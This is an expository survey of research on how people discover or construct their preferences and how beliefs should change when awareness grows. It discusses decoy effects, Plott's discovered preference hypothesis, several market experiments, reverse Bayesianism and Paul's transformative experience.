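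The argument partly explains the effects of decoys and compromises. A shopper who knows that her tastes are average, but doesn't know what the market offers, may sensibly choose the middle option on the shelf. Prelec and colleagues asked people how their tastes compared with other people's and how good each product was relative to the market, then used the answers to predict how a third option should affect their choices. The real effects were somewhat larger than predicted, but inferences of this kind explained most of them. Mishra, Umesh and Stem (1993), in *Antecedents of the Attraction Effect*, also found that the strength of the decoy effect depended on people's knowledge of the product and on how popular they thought the decoy was, as one would expect if they treat the menu as evidence.

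Some menu effects are hard to explain in this way. Simonson and Tversky showed students five microwave ovens before asking them to choose from a shortlist. When the shortlist was an Emerson and a smaller Panasonic at 35% off, 43% chose the Panasonic. When it also included a larger Panasonic at 10% off, 60% chose the smaller one. Everyone had already seen all the ovens, so the longer shortlist gave them no new information about what was available. The evidence is modest, since each group had 60 students and the result only just passed a one-sided test. The gift experiment is a clearer exception. If a coupon for a book is worth $12 to you, you learn nothing about how much you will enjoy the book from seeing one offered for $5 or $15.

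The argument also does not cover the original bets, which McKenzie and colleagues do not discuss. The students and the casino players knew the exact odds and prizes both when they chose and when they named prices. Being asked for a price gave them no new information, so their reversals cannot be reasonable changes of belief.

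## Whether experience settles preferences

Most of the people who reversed their preferences between bets, or whose social security number affected what they would pay for a keyboard, were doing an unfamiliar task for the first time. Many economists have replied that such results are weak evidence about choices people make every week. On this view, the commuter would learn with practice to set prices on cycling and the bus that match her choices between them, and she would learn what the ferry is worth to her after a few crossings.

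### Plott's hypothesis and its rival

Charles Plott set out the best known version of this reply, the discovered preference hypothesis, in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). He proposed that each person has coherent preferences that her decisions may not yet reveal, and that people "acquire an understanding of what they want through a process of reflection and practice". He described three stages. Newcomers to a task choose impulsively and show systematic biases. After repeated choices with real consequences, they take account of their circumstances and choose more consistently. Eventually they also anticipate that other people will choose rationally, which matters in markets and games.

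Practice gives people chances to notice mistakes, feedback shows them the results of their choices, and incentives give them a reason to pay attention. If Plott is right, anomalies such as preference reversals should shrink when people have enough of all three. Theorists could then use the rational choice model to explain the general tendency and psychology to explain departures from it.

Kahneman objected to this division of labour. As Sugden recounts, he compared it to a science of vision that takes accurate perception for granted and explains only illusions. For example, people overestimate distances in fog, which shows that they use blur to judge distance. This helps to explain why they get distances right in clear weather. In the same way, whatever makes people inconsistent in one task may also produce their consistent choices in another.

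Plott's hypothesis is also hard to test, because a defender can blame any anomaly on too little practice. In *Discovered preferences and the experimental evidence of violations of expected utility theory*, Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (2001) noted that the hypothesis seems to protect expected utility theory from experimental evidence. A fair test has to give people adequate opportunities and incentives to find out which actions suit them best.

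The rival view is that experience builds a preference that wasn't there before. *Constructing Stable Preferences* (Hoeffler and Ariely, 1999) suggests that people construct their preferences when they first meet a type of product and develop stable ones as they gain experience. Both views predict that choices become more consistent with practice. But if the preferences existed all along, two groups with the same mix of tastes should arrive at the same values, however they started. If experience builds preferences, groups with different histories could settle on different values and be equally consistent.

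### The trap of the untried option

Even if people do have preferences to discover, they may stop looking too early. Suppose the commuter knows that cycling is worth 8 to her. She has tried neither the tram nor the ferry and has to guess their values:

| | True value to her | First guess | Belief after trying the tram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Tram | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Ferry | 10 | 5 | 5 |

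On Monday she takes the tram, which looks best, and learns that it is worth only 6. From Tuesday onwards she cycles. Trying the tram corrected her overestimate of it, but she underestimates the ferry, so she never takes it and gets 2 points fewer every day than it would give her. Someone who started watching her on Tuesday would see stable choices.

She might try the ferry anyway, to see whether she likes it. Suppose she thinks it is equally likely to be worth 0 or 10 points. She loses 3 points on average by trying it, because she gives up 8 from cycling for an expected 5. But she also has an even chance of gaining 2 points on each later day the ferry runs, an average of 1 point a day. So the trial is worthwhile only if she expects more than three such days. If cycling were worth 9, she would lose 4 points on average by trying the ferry and gain an average of half a point on each later day,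 so she would need more than eight. If she were certain that the ferry was worth 5, she would have no reason to try it.

Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019) studied this trap in *Preference Discovery*. They had 646 people play an online shopping game with bread and ten fictional fruits. Bread was always available and worth 65 points. Each fruit had a fixed value between 50 and 80 points, but players at first saw only a guess, which could be off by up to 25 points for some players and 49 for others. Buying one unit of a fruit revealed its true value. Each round offered a random selection of fruits, and players could buy three or six units per round for ten or twenty rounds. They earned a dollar for every thousand points.

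By the end of twenty rounds, players had tried about 87% of the goods, and half had tried everything. Three quarters of players bought nothing new in the last five rounds. As in the commuter's case, players were less likely to have tried a fruit if it was rare, if the first guess at its value was low, or if the alternatives were valuable. They tried more when they had more rounds or more to spend. Less reliable guesses made players more willing to try fruits that looked bad, presumably because a bad first impression then meant less.

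The players also became too pessimistic about the fruits they had never tried. Their guesses were right on average at the start, but by round 20 they were about 15 points too low. About a third of the players with twenty rounds had tried every fruit that looked better than bread but had missed at least one that really was better. Some of them might still have tried fruits that looked worse. Even if players were as willing to experiment as they reasonably could be, 12% had no reason to try another fruit and were still missing a better one.

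In the final round, players with twenty rounds earned 95.4% of what they could have earned by choosing according to their true values. The trap probably doesn't account for all of the shortfall, because in 21% of choices across the experiment, players bought a good they had tried when a better one they had also tried was available. The game also assigned everyone true values, so it shows what would happen if Plott were right but cannot test whether he is. Still, Delaney and colleagues conclude from it that stable choices are poor evidence of discovered preferences, because the person may have stopped trying new things.

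Learning is probably harder outside the game, where one trial rarely reveals the exact value of a good. An earlier version of *Preference Discovery* includes a model in which forgetting and experiences that vary by chance can make the problem worse. Lessons that carry over from one good to another may or may not help.

Someone can also try everything and still not learn what she likes, if she always tries things together. Suppose the commuter buys a coffee on every ferry crossing. She believes the crossing and the coffee are worth 5 points each, but the crossing is worth 7 and the coffee 3. She expects 10 points each morning and on average gets 10, so nothing prompts her to correct either belief. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, show that a seller who knew a customer's errors could design such bundles to stop her from learning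 while she continues to buy.

Their model treats the consumer as a statistician who estimates the value of each good from all her past experiences. More experience doesn't always make her estimates more precise. Suppose her enjoyment varies from day to day with variance σ². If she has five ferry crossings without coffee and five coffees on land, her estimate of each good's value has variance σ²/5. If she takes twice as many crossings but has coffee on nine of the ten, her estimate for the crossing depends entirely on the one trip without coffee, so its variance is σ², five times as large.

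Della Lena and colleagues point out that a rational learner in this position can give shifting and inconsistent valuations, much like someone who constructs her preferences on the spot. Her true preferences stay fixed throughout, but only because the model assumes so. She learns faster when she tries goods separately or in unusual combinations, and more slowly when she is offered more of the popular combinations she already knows.

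### What practice and feedback change

The clearest support for Plott comes from an experiment on how people treat probabilities. Many people choose as if small probabilities were larger than they are and large ones smaller. If the weights they give to outcomes are plotted against the true probabilities, the result is a curve, but expected utility theory requires a straight line. In the experiment, 62 people made repeated choices between gambles with real incentives. Some saw the result of each gamble immediately after choosing it, and their weights moved significantly towards the straight line. The rest did not get this feedback, and their weights showed no such movement. Delaney and colleagues cite a similar finding about the Allais paradox, a pair of choices that violates expected utility theory. Repetition reduced the violations only when people received feedback.

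So feedback seems to matter more than practice alone, as Plott's hypothesis would suggest. But watching gambles play out may simply teach people how often a 10% chance comes up. That would correct their misjudgement of probabilities without showing that they had a settled attitude to risk all along.

Market experiments raise a similar problem. In several that Delaney and colleagues review, the gap between willingness to pay and willingness to accept shrank as people repeated the task. In another, researchers told participants what a good was worth in cash, and bids converged on that value. The researchers knew the right answer in that case, but when people trade something real, nobody knows what it is truly worth to them, so their bids could converge on an unrelated number.

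Tufano (2008), in *Are 'True' Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets*, tested this possibility with 200 students and a drink made of equal parts vinegar and Lucozade. The students each drank a 30 ml sample and were then randomly assigned to one of 32 markets, with five or seven people in each. In each of six rounds, they stated how much they would need to be paid to drink another 60 ml. The middle bid became the price, and everyone who bid less drank the mixture and received that price.

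If the students were discovering their preferences, their errors might shrink, and bids might drift up or down in every market. But random assignment gave the markets similar mixes of tastes, so their average bids should have stayed close together. Under the alternative, which Loomes, Starmer and Sugden call shaping, people with vague preferences move their bids towards the last price they saw, so each market would settle on its own price.

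The results support shaping. Differences between markets accounted for 17% of the variation in bids in the first round, no more than chance would produce, and 57% by the sixth. Tufano also estimates that students moved their bids about 77% of the way towards the last price each time. That figure may be too high, because a student who bids unusually high in one round will tend to bid lower in the next even if she ignores the price. But such random variation cannot explain why bids in different markets diverged.

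Students who kept bidding above the price never drank more than the sample, so a defender of discovery could object that they had little practice. But too little practice should have left the markets about as similar as they were at first, and they diverged. The same explanation fits the anchored auctions for the unpleasant sound, where each group's bids converged on a price that reflected its anchor.

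Sugden and several colleagues ran other tests of Plott's hypothesis and found that violations of expected utility theory often persisted after repeated, paid experience. Preference reversals also led Sugden and his co-authors to doubt that repeated markets generally reveal anomaly-free preferences, even among the traders whose bids set the price.

Hoeffler and Ariely studied which kinds of experience make preferences more stable. They had 84 students compare annoying sounds that differed in loudness, length and the number of points the listener earned. In the first stage, one group only read descriptions of the sounds and a second listened to them. A third group made easy choices, in which one sound was clearly better, and a fourth made hard choices that required trade-offs. Everyone then chose between all 45 pairs of ten new sounds and finally rated the ten.

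Students' choices came to agree better with their final ratings. In the group that had only listened, 35% of the first nine choices contradicted the ratings, compared with 21% of the last nine. Hoeffler and Ariely conclude that hard choices stabilise preferences fastest, but the groups did not differ significantly in their total number of contradictions. They differed more clearly in confidence. Students who had made easy choices felt surer of their later choices than those who had made hard ones but were no more consistent, so a person's confidence in her preference is a poor guide to how stable it is.

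In another of their studies, 39 students made twelve choices, each from three microwave ovens, and then rated all the ovens. They chose faster with practice, and the share of choices that contradicted their ratings fell from 60% in the first six choices to 49% in the last six. Random choices would contradict the ratings about two thirds of the time, so the students improved but were still far from a settled ranking. The later choices were also closer in time to the ratings, so memory may explain some of the agreement.

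### Whether a learnt preference carries over

A preference that people learn in one setting is more useful if they keep it in the next. Decoys offer a way to test whether they do, because a decoy can lead people to choose an option for a reason that disappears when the menu changes. Someone who picks a restaurant because it is clearly better than another one nearby may learn nothing about how she weighs quality against distance. Or she may notice how much quality each option offers for the extra drive and form a view about the trade-off.

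Amir and Levav (2008), in *Choice construction versus preference construction*, support the first possibility. In their account, people who practise with decoys learn to use the decoy as a cue but remain unsure how much each attribute matters to them. They learn a way of choosing from that kind of menu, which is little help elsewhere.

Shen and Liu (2016), in *Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences*, found the opposite. In their first experiment, 51 business students chose between two options in each of six product categories, such as toothpastes that differed in whitening and fresh breath. Another 49 students chose from the same pairs with a decoy added, and 18 did an unrelated task. After about five minutes of other questions, everyone chose from the original pairs with a compromise option added in the middle. People who are unsure of their priorities should be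 more likely to choose the compromise. Here are the shares of choices that went to it:

| First session | Chose the compromise later |
|---|---|
| Unrelated task | 49% |
| Two options | 47% |
| Two options and a decoy | 31% |

The same pattern appeared among students who had chosen the option the decoy favoured. They later took the compromise 28% of the time, compared with 40% for students who had chosen the equivalent option without a decoy. Some students in the decoy group presumably chose the favoured option only because of the decoy, which should have made them more willing to abandon it.

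The students may have just remembered their earlier choices. Shen and Liu addressed this in a second experiment with six choices of computer, which would be harder to remember, and the effect persisted. The statistics are probably less certain than they look, because each student contributed six choices to the totals and these are unlikely to be independent. Oddly, students learned nothing measurable from choosing between two options, even though those choices required the kind of trade-off that Hoeffler and Ariely consider most useful.

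Even if the effect is real, it doesn't support discovery, because Shen and Liu decided which option each decoy would favour. If the students learnt their priorities from these menus and kept them, those priorities depended partly on the experimenters' design.

Researchers also disagree about how long constructed preferences last. Shen and Liu cite 2008 work by Simon and colleagues in which the preferences faded within minutes, and 2012 work by Sharot and colleagues in which they lasted for years.

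Familiar choices are not perfectly stable either. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency* (2025) compares experiments with supermarket records and suggests that consistency in the laboratory partly reflects how well people discover their preferences in a new environment. Shopping is more routine, but shoppers' preferences between meat and vegetables were noticeably different in spring than in autumn and winter. Some of the apparent inconsistency may arise because combining two seasons' purchases gives more chances to find a contradiction.

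### Inherent preferences

Itamar Simonson's experiments with Tversky helped establish that preferences depend on context, but in 2008 he argued that researchers had come to overstate how much people construct their preferences. He held that people also have inherent preferences, or dispositions to like or dislike things. These can lie dormant until a person encounters the thing, and can even concern products that nobody has invented yet. In one of his examples, a shopper may choose the medium pillow because it is in the middle of the range, but how well she sleeps on it depends on her neck and her habits. Similarly, the commuter's sense of balance may already determine whether the ferry will make her ill, though she has never been on a boat.

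James Bettman, Mary Frances Luce and John Payne replied that it is extremely difficult to prove that an inherent preference exists, because researchers only see people respond in one context or another. They suggested instead that researchers study what makes preferences more or less stable.

The seasickness example is convincing because it concerns how an experience will feel. It is weaker evidence that the commuter has an inherent ranking of the ferry against the bus, because she would also need a view about how much discomfort a faster journey is worth. Her body may determine how the ferry will feel without determining that view.

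Acquired tastes are a harder case for Simonson. Hoeffler and Ariely note that many people dislike their first sip of beer, start with light, sweet beers, and later come to prefer bitter ones. The amount of bitterness these drinkers want changes, so they are not just becoming surer of a fixed preference. If we said they were always disposed to like bitter beer after enough practice, then whatever anyone ends up liking would count as an inherent preference, and the critics would be right that nobody can test the idea.

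In an email exchange that Sugden published, Kahneman suggested that people can sometimes recognise which of their conflicting answers is really theirs. People who imagine losing a theatre ticket are less willing to buy another than people who imagine losing the same amount of cash. In informal trials, people who considered the lost ticket first often changed their minds and decided to buy after considering the lost cash. Those who took the questions in the other order stayed with their decision to buy. But when people saw both versions of the disease problem, in which 600 lives are at stake, they were dumbfounded and felt that neither answer was closer to what they wanted. Sugden doubts that people's judgements about their true selves are stable enough for this approach to work widely.

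### Telling discovery from construction

Ferreira and Gravel (2024), in *Revealing preference discovery*, work out which sequences of choices are compatible with a person discovering her preferences. Standard tests of consistency ignore the order in which people choose. Ferreira and Gravel take it into account because a person who changes her mind after trying something new may be learning what she prefers, an explanation that is less plausible if she had already tried both options. In their models, a person learns her definite preference for an option after trying it once.

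Here are two travellers who are new to Indian food. They choose the same dishes from the same menus, but in a different order:

| Meal | First traveller's menu | Choice | Second traveller's menu | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dahl, paneer, dosa | Paneer | Paneer, dosa | Paneer |
| 2 | Dahl, paneer | Dahl | Dahl, dosa | Dahl |
| 3 | Paneer, dosa | Paneer | Dahl, paneer, dosa | Paneer |
| 4 | Dahl, dosa | Dahl | Dahl, paneer | Dahl |

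Both travellers choose paneer over dahl at one meal and dahl over paneer at another. The first had never eaten dahl when she chose paneer, so she could have discovered later that she prefers dahl. The second had eaten both dishes before her third meal, so her last two choices contradict each other, and no fixed preference learned after one taste can explain them.

The least demanding model assumes nothing about what people expect from untried options. It requires only that each person have a single strict ranking, and that whenever she chooses an option she has already tried, it ranks above every other tried option on the menu. The model allows any choice of an untried option.

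A stricter model assumes that people also begin with a ranking of the untried options and change an option's position only when they first try it. Its test treats "untried dosa" and "tried dosa" as different options and requires one strict ranking of all such options. Suppose a traveller who has tried paneer chooses it over untried dahl, then chooses untried dahl over untried dosa, and then untried dosa over paneer. These choices pass the first test but fail this one because they form a cycle. The model uses a more restricted form of the redescription that can make the choices of Erna, the polite dinner guest, consistent, since a dish's description can change only once, when it is first tasted.

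In the strictest of the three models, people expect everything they haven't tried to be equally good. Someone who gives up paneer for untried dosa must have found paneer worse than she expects an unknown dish to be. If she later chooses paneer over untried dahl, her two choices are inconsistent with the model.

All three models assume that people ignore the future. Ferreira and Gravel also consider people who know which options will return. Someone might be more eager to try a dish that will be available again, because she can use what she learns. Or she might try something addictive only if it will never be offered again. So a choice that looks inconsistent may make sense once an observer knows what the person expected to be offered next.

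These tests can rule out particular kinds of discovery, but passing them doesn't show that a preference existed beforehand. A traveller who makes up her mind about dahl while eating it, and then sticks to it, passes as well as one who discovers a preference she already had. Failing the tests doesn't prove there was no earlier preference either, because a defender of discovery can say that one taste was not enough to reveal it.

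To separate the two views, researchers have to give similar people different histories and see whether they end up with the same preferences. Everyone must get to try the same options. Otherwise, rankings could differ because some people never tried an option, even if everyone has preferences to discover. For the ferry, researchers could give two random groups of newcomers the same free crossings, tell one group that the usual fare is £2 and the other that it is £8, and explain that the figure was chosen by chance. A month later, they could ask everyone how much they would pay for a crossing. If the crossings reveal a value people already had, the two groups should give similar answers.

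## Outcomes the agent had never conceived of or experienced

A commuter who takes a few free ferry crossings knows beforehand that she has something to find out. But she can also be unaware of a possibility altogether. Suppose she has never considered that the ferry might run aground and strand its passengers for hours. She then has no utility for this outcome and no probability, not even a low one, although Savage's theory would have required her to list it at the outset. When a colleague mentions it, she undergoes what philosophers and economists call awareness growth.

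In 1966 the economist Kelvin Lancaster complained that consumer theory could not handle new goods. Each new good required a completely new utility function, and a theorist could learn nothing about it even from a full map of someone's old preferences. Lancaster called such a theory "remarkably empty". The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø, who quote him with approval in *Probabilistic Sophistication and Reverse Bayesianism* (2013), have tried to work out what an agent can keep when it discovers a new outcome.

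### How a new consequence adds states

Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, build states out of acts and consequences. A state specifies the consequence that each act would have. If the commuter can cycle or take the ferry, and can arrive on time or late, there are four states. With m acts and n consequences there are nᵐ. Once she knows that she could be stranded, she has three consequences and nine states:

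| | Ferry on time | Ferry late | Ferry stranded |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bicycle on time** | old | old | new |
| **Bicycle late** | old | old | new |
| **Bicycle stranded** | new | new | new |

If she thinks a bicycle can't strand her, she gives the bottom row a probability of zero, and only two new states matter.

Other discoveries split the existing states. If a tram line opens, each of the four original states becomes two, because the tram could be on time or late. An agent can also discover a link between an act and a consequence when she already knew of both. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. They knew about yellow fever, but not that the mosquitoes breeding in the bowls carried it.

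At each level of awareness, the agent in this model maximises expected utility. Two axioms connect her preferences before and after a new consequence:

- **Invariant risk preferences:** her ranking of lotteries with known odds and known consequences stays the same.
- **Awareness consistency:** if two acts have the same consequence as each other in every new state, she ranks them as she did when she considered only the old states.

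Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020), in a generalisation also titled *Reverse Bayesianism*, report that Dominiak and Tserenjigmid proved the first axiom redundant. The argument therefore rests on awareness consistency, which leads to the rule that the old states keep their relative probabilities.

A pair of bets shows why the ratio between the old states' probabilities stays the same when new states are added. Suppose two old states have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3. One bet gives the agent 6 units of utility in the first state and none elsewhere, and another gives her 10 units in the second state and none elsewhere. Both have an expected utility of 3, so she is indifferent between them. Now add some new states in which both bets give her the same utility. By awareness consistency she is still indifferent, and the new states contribute equally to both bets' expected utility. So 6 times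 the first state's new probability must equal 10 times the second's, and the ratio is still 5 to 3.

Karni and Vierø call this reverse Bayesianism. In ordinary Bayesian learning, an agent who rules out some states scales up the probabilities of the rest in proportion. When she becomes aware of new states, she instead scales the old probabilities down in proportion to make room for them. If she later ruled out the new states, she would return to her original probabilities.

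### A ranking that flips

The rule keeps relative probabilities fixed, but the ranking of acts can still change. Suppose the commuter is choosing between the ferry (f) and the bus (g), and distinguishes calm, foggy and windy mornings. She then learns about the sandbank and assigns a probability of 0.1 to mornings when the ferry would hit it. On those mornings, the bus is worth 5 to her and the ferry is worth u.

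| | Calm | Foggy | Windy | Sandbank | Expected utility before | Expected utility after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | – | | |
| New probability | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.1 | | |
| Ferry (f) | 10 | 0 | 5 | u | 6 | 5.4 + 0.1u |
| Bus (g) | 4 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 5.6 | 5.54 |

She used to prefer the ferry, which had an expected utility of 6 against the bus's 5.6. If u is the utility of being stranded, she now prefers the bus when 5.4 + 0.1u is less than 5.54, which is when u is below 1.4. Her preference can change even though her old utilities are the same and calm mornings are still five thirds as likely as foggy ones. Whether it changes also depends on the probability of the new state. If u is 0, she switches to the bus at any probability above about 7.4%. If u is 5 or more, she doesn't switch at any probability.

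Learning that the tram exists could not reverse her preference between the ferry and the bus in this way. Karni and Vierø point out that a new act only divides each old state into smaller ones. The probabilities of these smaller states add up to the old state's probability, so the old acts keep their expected utilities.

The model leaves the commuter to settle both the probability of the sandbank and the value of u. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't determine an agent's initial probabilities either. That is a fair reply, but leaving these values open limits what an observer can predict. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) mentions a criticism by Chambers and Hayashi that, after the discovery of a new consequence, the model makes no definite predictions about choices among the available acts. Someone who knew all the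 commuter's old utilities and probabilities still couldn't tell whether she would take the ferry tomorrow.

Extra assumptions can supply some of the missing probabilities. Chakravarty and colleagues assume that the results of different acts are independent. If the bicycle gets the commuter to work on time with probability 0.8, and she learns that the ferry strands people on 10% of mornings, the state "bicycle on time, ferry stranded" has probability 0.08 and "bicycle late, ferry stranded" has probability 0.02. But the assumption would be false if the same storms slowed cyclists and drove ferries aground.

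An agent can also use past observations to estimate the chance of something new. Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, analyses a rule that the mathematician Augustus De Morgan proposed in 1838. After T observations, the rule gives a chance of 1/(T + 1) that the next one will be of a new kind, and k/(T + 1) that it will be of a kind already seen k times. After seven calm crossings and three rough ones, the commuter gives 1/11 to something new, 7/11 to calm and 3/11 to rough. If the next crossing ends on the sandbank, the chances become 1/12 for something new, 7/12 for calm, 3/12 for rough and 1/12 for another grounding. The ratio of calm to rough is still 7 to 3, as reverse Bayesianism requires. Schipper shows that some other reasonable-looking ways of forming beliefs about novelty do not preserve such ratios.

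### Objections to the axioms

Karni and Vierø themselves came to think awareness consistency was too strong. In their later framework, they consider someone who dislikes disappointment. Suppose the bus always gives the commuter a tolerable trip, while the ferry gives her either a lovely trip or a miserable one. She prefers the bus because it can't disappoint her. Then she learns that on some mornings floods would make both trips miserable. The two acts have the same consequence in the new state, so awareness consistency requires that she still prefer the bus. But the bus no longer protects her from disappointment, and she might reasonably come to prefer the ferry.

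The later framework permits this switch. It drops expected utility and replaces awareness consistency with a weaker axiom about bets on single states. The old states keep their relative probabilities even so, which shows that the rule for beliefs does not depend on the stricter theory of preference.

A discovery can also rule out something the agent used to believe. Karni and colleagues describe an injured athlete who thinks a painkiller gives him an even chance of competing next month, and that without it he will have to wait until next year. He then learns that the drug is addictive and that if he takes it, he will need rehabilitation and may never compete again. Competing next month is therefore no longer possible. The revised rule applies only to old states that remain possible after the discovery. In this example only one does, so there is no ratio to preserve.

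Steele and Stefánsson attack the rule for beliefs directly in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*. They describe someone who sees his partner slip into his best friend's house after claiming to be working late. He is almost sure the two are having an affair. Then another friend suggests that the two could be planning a surprise party for him. He had not thought of this, and an affair now seems much less likely relative to an innocent friendship.

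A defender can handle this case by carefully specifying which states are old. Suppose the agent gave probability 0.8 to an affair and 0.2 to friendship without a party. If he then gives 0.6 to friendship with a party, the old states shrink to 0.32 and 0.08, still in the ratio 4 to 1. Friendship now totals 0.68, so an affair has become the less likely explanation even though he has followed the rule.

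Another of their cases is harder to handle this way. You are wondering whether the film at your local cinema is a thriller or a comedy. It occurs to you for the first time that the dialogue could be simple or difficult. You expect the cinema's owner to choose films with simple dialogue, which you associate with thrillers, so you become more confident that the film is a thriller. The new distinction divides both old possibilities, so there is no additional state that could account for the change in your confidence.

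The defender could say that the discovery gave you ordinary information as well as widening your awareness. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) makes the general point that an agent can follow the ratio rule and still report changed ratios because of such information. Halpern and Piermont (2020), in *Dynamic Awareness*, also stress that telling people about a possibility may have both effects, and they offer a rival model for agents who can reason about what they might be unaware of. But you already knew what the owner was like and have only noticed that it matters. If noticing counts as new information, it is hard to see what could ever violate the rule. According to the abstract of a talk at Stockholm University, Steele and Stefánsson conclude that the rule is not generally fitting and that a more restricted one should replace it.

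The philosopher Anna Mahtani raised a different problem in 2021. Suppose you are staying in a flat that Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord, and you hear singing in the shower. You think it equally likely to be Bob or the landlord. Since Bob is the only tenant you know of, you also give a probability of one half to "a tenant is singing". You then realise there may be a second tenant. If "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" must both stay as likely as "the landlord is singing", they must be as likely as each other, so the probability that the second tenant is singing must be zero.

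In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) accepts that Mahtani's cases are counterexamples. He proposes that when awareness grows, the agent first revises her view of what the possibilities are, and only then extends her probabilities to them. In the flat example, she would have to decide whether "a tenant" still refers only to the old possibility, that Bob is singing, or now covers more. Karni and Vierø's model avoids the contradiction because it applies the rule to old states, whatever words describe them, but an agent who thinks in words has to work out for herself whether her words still describe the same states.

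Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, questions why an agent should trust the ratios between her old probabilities when she has just learned that her understanding of what was possible was incomplete. In his model, she has several views about the probabilities and acts on the one she finds most credible. Suppose she is 90% confident that two old possibilities are equally likely and 10% confident that the first is twice as likely as the second. A discovery splits the first view into ten more detailed versions, each with 9% of her confidence, while the second view has only one detailed version, with 10%. She now acts on the second view, so her ratio changes from 1:1 to 2:1. This result depends on her acting on a single view, and the ratio would stay the same if she averaged over all of them.

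### Experiments on growing awareness

Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2020) tested in *Reverse Bayesianism* whether people keep the ratios between their existing probabilities when they discover a new outcome. In the first of two experiments, participants watched twenty draws from an urn containing two prizes, worth 80 and 190 tokens, and estimated the chance of each. The experimenters then revealed a second urn containing a new prize, poured its contents into the first and asked for new estimates. In the second experiment, participants drew coloured marbles one at a time from an urn without knowing which colours it held. Participants did not systematically depart from the ratio rule in either experiment, although they made other well-known mistakes in updating their beliefs.

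These conditions favoured the rule, because adding red marbles to an urn with equal numbers of black and white ones necessarily leaves black and white equally likely. *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the research, adds a case in which the old set of possibilities might not remain part of the new one. When a complete change of regime was possible, people eventually abandoned their old model for a different one.

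Others have tested whether discoveries change people's attitudes to risk. Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, report that Ma and Schipper found no significant change, while Mengel, Tsakas and Vostroknutov found that exposure to an incompletely described environment altered people's risk preferences. Ma and Schipper respond that people in Mengel, Tsakas and Vostroknutov's experiment may have suspected that more surprises were coming, so their choices could reflect their feelings about the unknown.

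### Putting a utility on the unknown

In the original model, every discovery surprises the commuter, and she never expects another. *Awareness of Unawareness* gives her some foresight by adding a consequence called "none of the above". It stands for whatever she has not thought of, which could be one thing, many things or nothing. Two acts and two known consequences again give nine states, but she can now describe five of them only partly or not at all.

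To measure the utility of "none of the above", Karni and Vierø need choices that involve it, and they allow only bets that somebody could settle. Somebody can deliver "none of the above" only if something new turns up, because otherwise there is nothing to hand over. So the agent ranks acts that yield this unknown consequence only in states where a discovery occurs. One axiom requires that her attitude to the unknown not depend on what the act would yield in other states. Given these choices and the usual axioms of expected utility, "none of the above" has a definite utility on the same scale as the known consequences.

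Their example is a choice between two medicines. One has been in use for years, while the other is new, did better in trials and might have side effects that nobody has imagined. Suppose a patient gives success a utility of 10 and failure 0, with these probabilities:

| | Success | Failure | Something unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old medicine | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| New medicine | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

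The old medicine has an expected utility of 6, and the new one has 7 plus a tenth of the utility of the unknown outcome. A patient who takes the old one therefore gives the unknown outcome a utility of −10 or less. She might bet that the new medicine is more likely to succeed and still refuse to take it. Karni and Vierø suggest that this pattern would show she is allowing for consequences she cannot describe.

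They interpret the number as an emotional attitude toward the unknown, not an estimate of how good the discovery will turn out to be. Of two people, the one who assigns the unknown a higher utility is more excited by it, and the other is more afraid. If the side effect proves to be vivid dreams, the patient gives those dreams their own utility, and none of the axioms connects it with the −10. She may find that she enjoys them without having been inconsistent. She can use the −10 to choose a medicine, but it doesn't determine where she ranks any particular new outcome.

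A discovery can also change how much she thinks remains hidden. Each newly mapped region of the Earth left less to explore, whereas the discovery of DNA's structure raised questions nobody could have asked before. In the model, the probability of "none of the above" can fall, rise or stay the same. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, people on average gave no probability to unseen prizes before the surprise. Afterwards, those whom the experimenters had warned about possible new prizes gave them some probability and put higher prices on the gamble, which suggests hope more than fear. In the marble experiment, about a third of participants still expected a new colour after thirty draws.

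### Outcomes known only by living through them

The commuter can describe the ferry's rocking perfectly well, but she has never felt it. In her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, the philosopher L. A. Paul argued that some of life's largest choices are like this, and that standard decision theory cannot guide them. Her main example is a couple deciding whether to have their first child. The argument runs roughly as follows:

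1. To choose rationally between outcomes, a person must assign a value to each. In many personal choices, this value depends on what it would be like for her to live through the outcome.
2. She can know what a radically new kind of experience is like only by having it.
3. Unless she knows what it is like, she cannot assign it a value.
4. So before she has had the experience, she cannot rationally choose either to have it or to avoid it in the standard way.

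Paul calls such experiences epistemically transformative. Many are also personally transformative, meaning they change what the person cares about. A woman who values her independence may readily give it up once she becomes a mother. Even if she could foresee how parenthood would feel, she would still have to decide whether to judge it by her present values or by the ones it would give her.

The second premise is more plausible for some experiences than for others. The volunteers who had never tasted tea-jelly could still imagine it from its ingredients, and the commuter can similarly piece together a ferry crossing. The premise holds only for experiences so unlike earlier ones that no combination of memories comes close. It is debatable whether parenthood is wholly of that kind, since it involves familiar things such as love, worry and lack of sleep.

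Most replies concentrate on the third premise. People who have never broken a leg don't know what it is like, but they know enough to avoid it because others have told them. Elizabeth Harman and other philosophers have argued that a prospective parent can likewise learn from testimony how good parenthood is likely to be. Paul objects that a particular woman can't learn from averages over many parents how she will respond. Parents' testimony is also problematic because, if having children changes people's values, parents judge their lives by values that the woman doesn't yet have. They would perhaps have been just as content without children.

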